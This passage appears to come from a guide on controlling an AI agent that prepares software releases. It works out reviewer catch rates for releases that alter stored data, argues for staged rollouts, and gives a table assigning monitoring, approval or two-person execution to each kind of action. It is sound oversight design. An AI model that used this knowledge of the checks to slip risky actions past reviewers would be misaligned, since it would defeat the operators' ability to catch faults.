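Some releases fail these conditions. Suppose the agent also prepares ten releases a month that permanently change stored data, and 5% of them are faulty, or six a year. If the company can accept one faulty release a year, somebody has to catch at least 83% (1 − 1/6) of them before release. A reviewer who catches 90% in tests would miss 0.6 a year. She should see the result of running the change on a copy of the database as well as the code, because code that looks harmless can still damage unusual records.

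Approved updates still need a staged release. A reviewer could easily have missed CrowdStrike's mismatch between 20 and 21 values, but releasing the update to a few computers first would have revealed it by crashing them. For device updates, the company should require approval and then release first to a small group whose machines it could repair by hand.

| Action | Undo window | Residual risk | Sufficient mode |
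|---|---|---|---|
| Write code in a separate workspace | Until somebody merges it | Low if the workspace has no production access | Continuous monitoring, with review before merging |
| Release an ordinary change | Until the fault causes lasting effects | 100,000 user-hours a month, equal to the limit | Continuous monitoring, with staged release and automatic rollback |
| Turn on a feature that has a tested switch | Until the feature causes lasting effects | Low if it changes no stored data | Continuous monitoring |
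| Release a change that permanently alters stored data | None without a clean backup | 6 faulty a year, limit 1 | Approval before release, then staged release |
| Update software that devices need in order to start | None by remote rollback once a device stops starting | One fault could disable every device | Approval before release, then staged release |
| Publish code outside the company | None once somebody has copied it | High if it may contain secrets | Approval after an automatic search for secrets |
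| Delete and recreate a production environment | Depends on separate backups, and the service is down meanwhile | One mistake could stop the business | None; the agent prepares the plan and two people carry it out |
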